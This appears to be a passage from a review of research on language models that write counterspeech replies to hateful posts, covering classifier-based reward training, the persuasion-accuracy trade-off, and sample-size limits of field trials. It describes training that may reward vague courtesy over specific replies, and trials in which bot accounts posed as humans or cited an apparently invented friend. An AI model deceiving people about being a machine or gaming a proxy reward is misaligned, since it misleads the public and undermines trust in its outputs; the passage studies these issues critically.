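Hong and colleagues used classifiers to predict what would happen in a thread after a model's reply, and rewarded the model based on those predictions. They did not post the replies. According to *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful text from language models, they also used prompts that encourage civil engagement.

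This makes it possible to try thousands of replies without exposing anyone to them, but the classifiers can learn only from what people happened to write. If vague courtesies such as C appear on Reddit mostly under mild comments, whose writers tend to return calmly anyway, the classifier will link vague courtesy with good outcomes, and the training will produce more of it. Something like this may have happened in Song and colleagues' comparison, where a model trained by this method gave the most polite and least specific replies.

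A classifier that reads only the text would also have made the same prediction for all four of Munger's accounts. Researchers could check such classifiers against the trials by feeding them the messages that Gennaro and colleagues posted and seeing whether the predicted order matches the order of the measured effects. If a classifier can't tell a perspective message from plain disapproval, there is little reason to train a model on its predictions.

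### Persuasion and truth

When Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbots became more persuasive by including more information, they also became less accurate. Even if each claim stayed as accurate as before, a reply with more claims would be more likely to contain a false one. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance of a false claim is 10% in a reply with one claim and 41% in a reply with five.

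Nobody has tested this trade-off for counterspeech on real authors. The messages in the Twitter trials are short appeals with almost no factual claims, so little in them could be inaccurate. A model that answers M with employment statistics is much more like the political chatbots, and there is a real risk that it will add impressive but inaccurate figures.

Short appeals can be untrue in other ways. Gennaro and colleagues ran accounts that mentioned an Asian-American friend whom such tweets had hurt. They changed the friend's group to suit the tweet, so the friend was presumably invented. The message still increased deletions, though not significantly after correction. Researchers also disguised their accounts. Bilewicz and colleagues bought a Reddit account with a history so that their bot would pass for a man, and only three of Munger's 242 subjects accused his accounts of being bots.

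Neither the Twitter trials nor Bilewicz and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when a platform labels the reply as machine-written, as the young survivors in Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups wanted. An honest label could easily weaken the reply's effect on behaviour. That effect therefore can't be used to measure truthfulness, because a false reply may be just as effective as a true one at getting a post deleted.

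### Which properties the trials tested

These trials measure persuasiveness, but they provide little evidence of how the other five properties contribute to it. Munger varied the sender. Hangartner, Bilewicz, Gennaro and their colleagues varied the strategy, such as empathy or disapproval, and Jahani and colleagues compared an advertisement with none. Only Bär and colleagues varied something close to one of the properties. They compared fixed replies with replies tailored to a particular post, which should be more relevant. But their comparison also changed who wrote the reply, and the tailored replies did no better.

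No trial compared a polite reply with a rude one that made the same point, or a true one with a false one. Bär and colleagues rotated five versions of each fixed message so that the replies would not look repetitive, but did not test whether this variety helped. No trial tested adequacy either, because few ethics committees would let researchers post replies like B, which agrees with M. The claim that a reply succeeds because it is polite, relevant or truthful is therefore mostly untested.

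Sample size is a large part of the reason. Suppose 7% of authors delete a post after a blunt version of A and 9% after a polite version. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives about 2,900 people per group, or 5,800 for one comparison, more than twice as many as in Bär and colleagues' whole trial. Hangartner and colleagues found 65 to 115 suitable tweets a day by checking them by hand. At that rate, finding enough authors to test politeness alone would take between 50 and 90 days.
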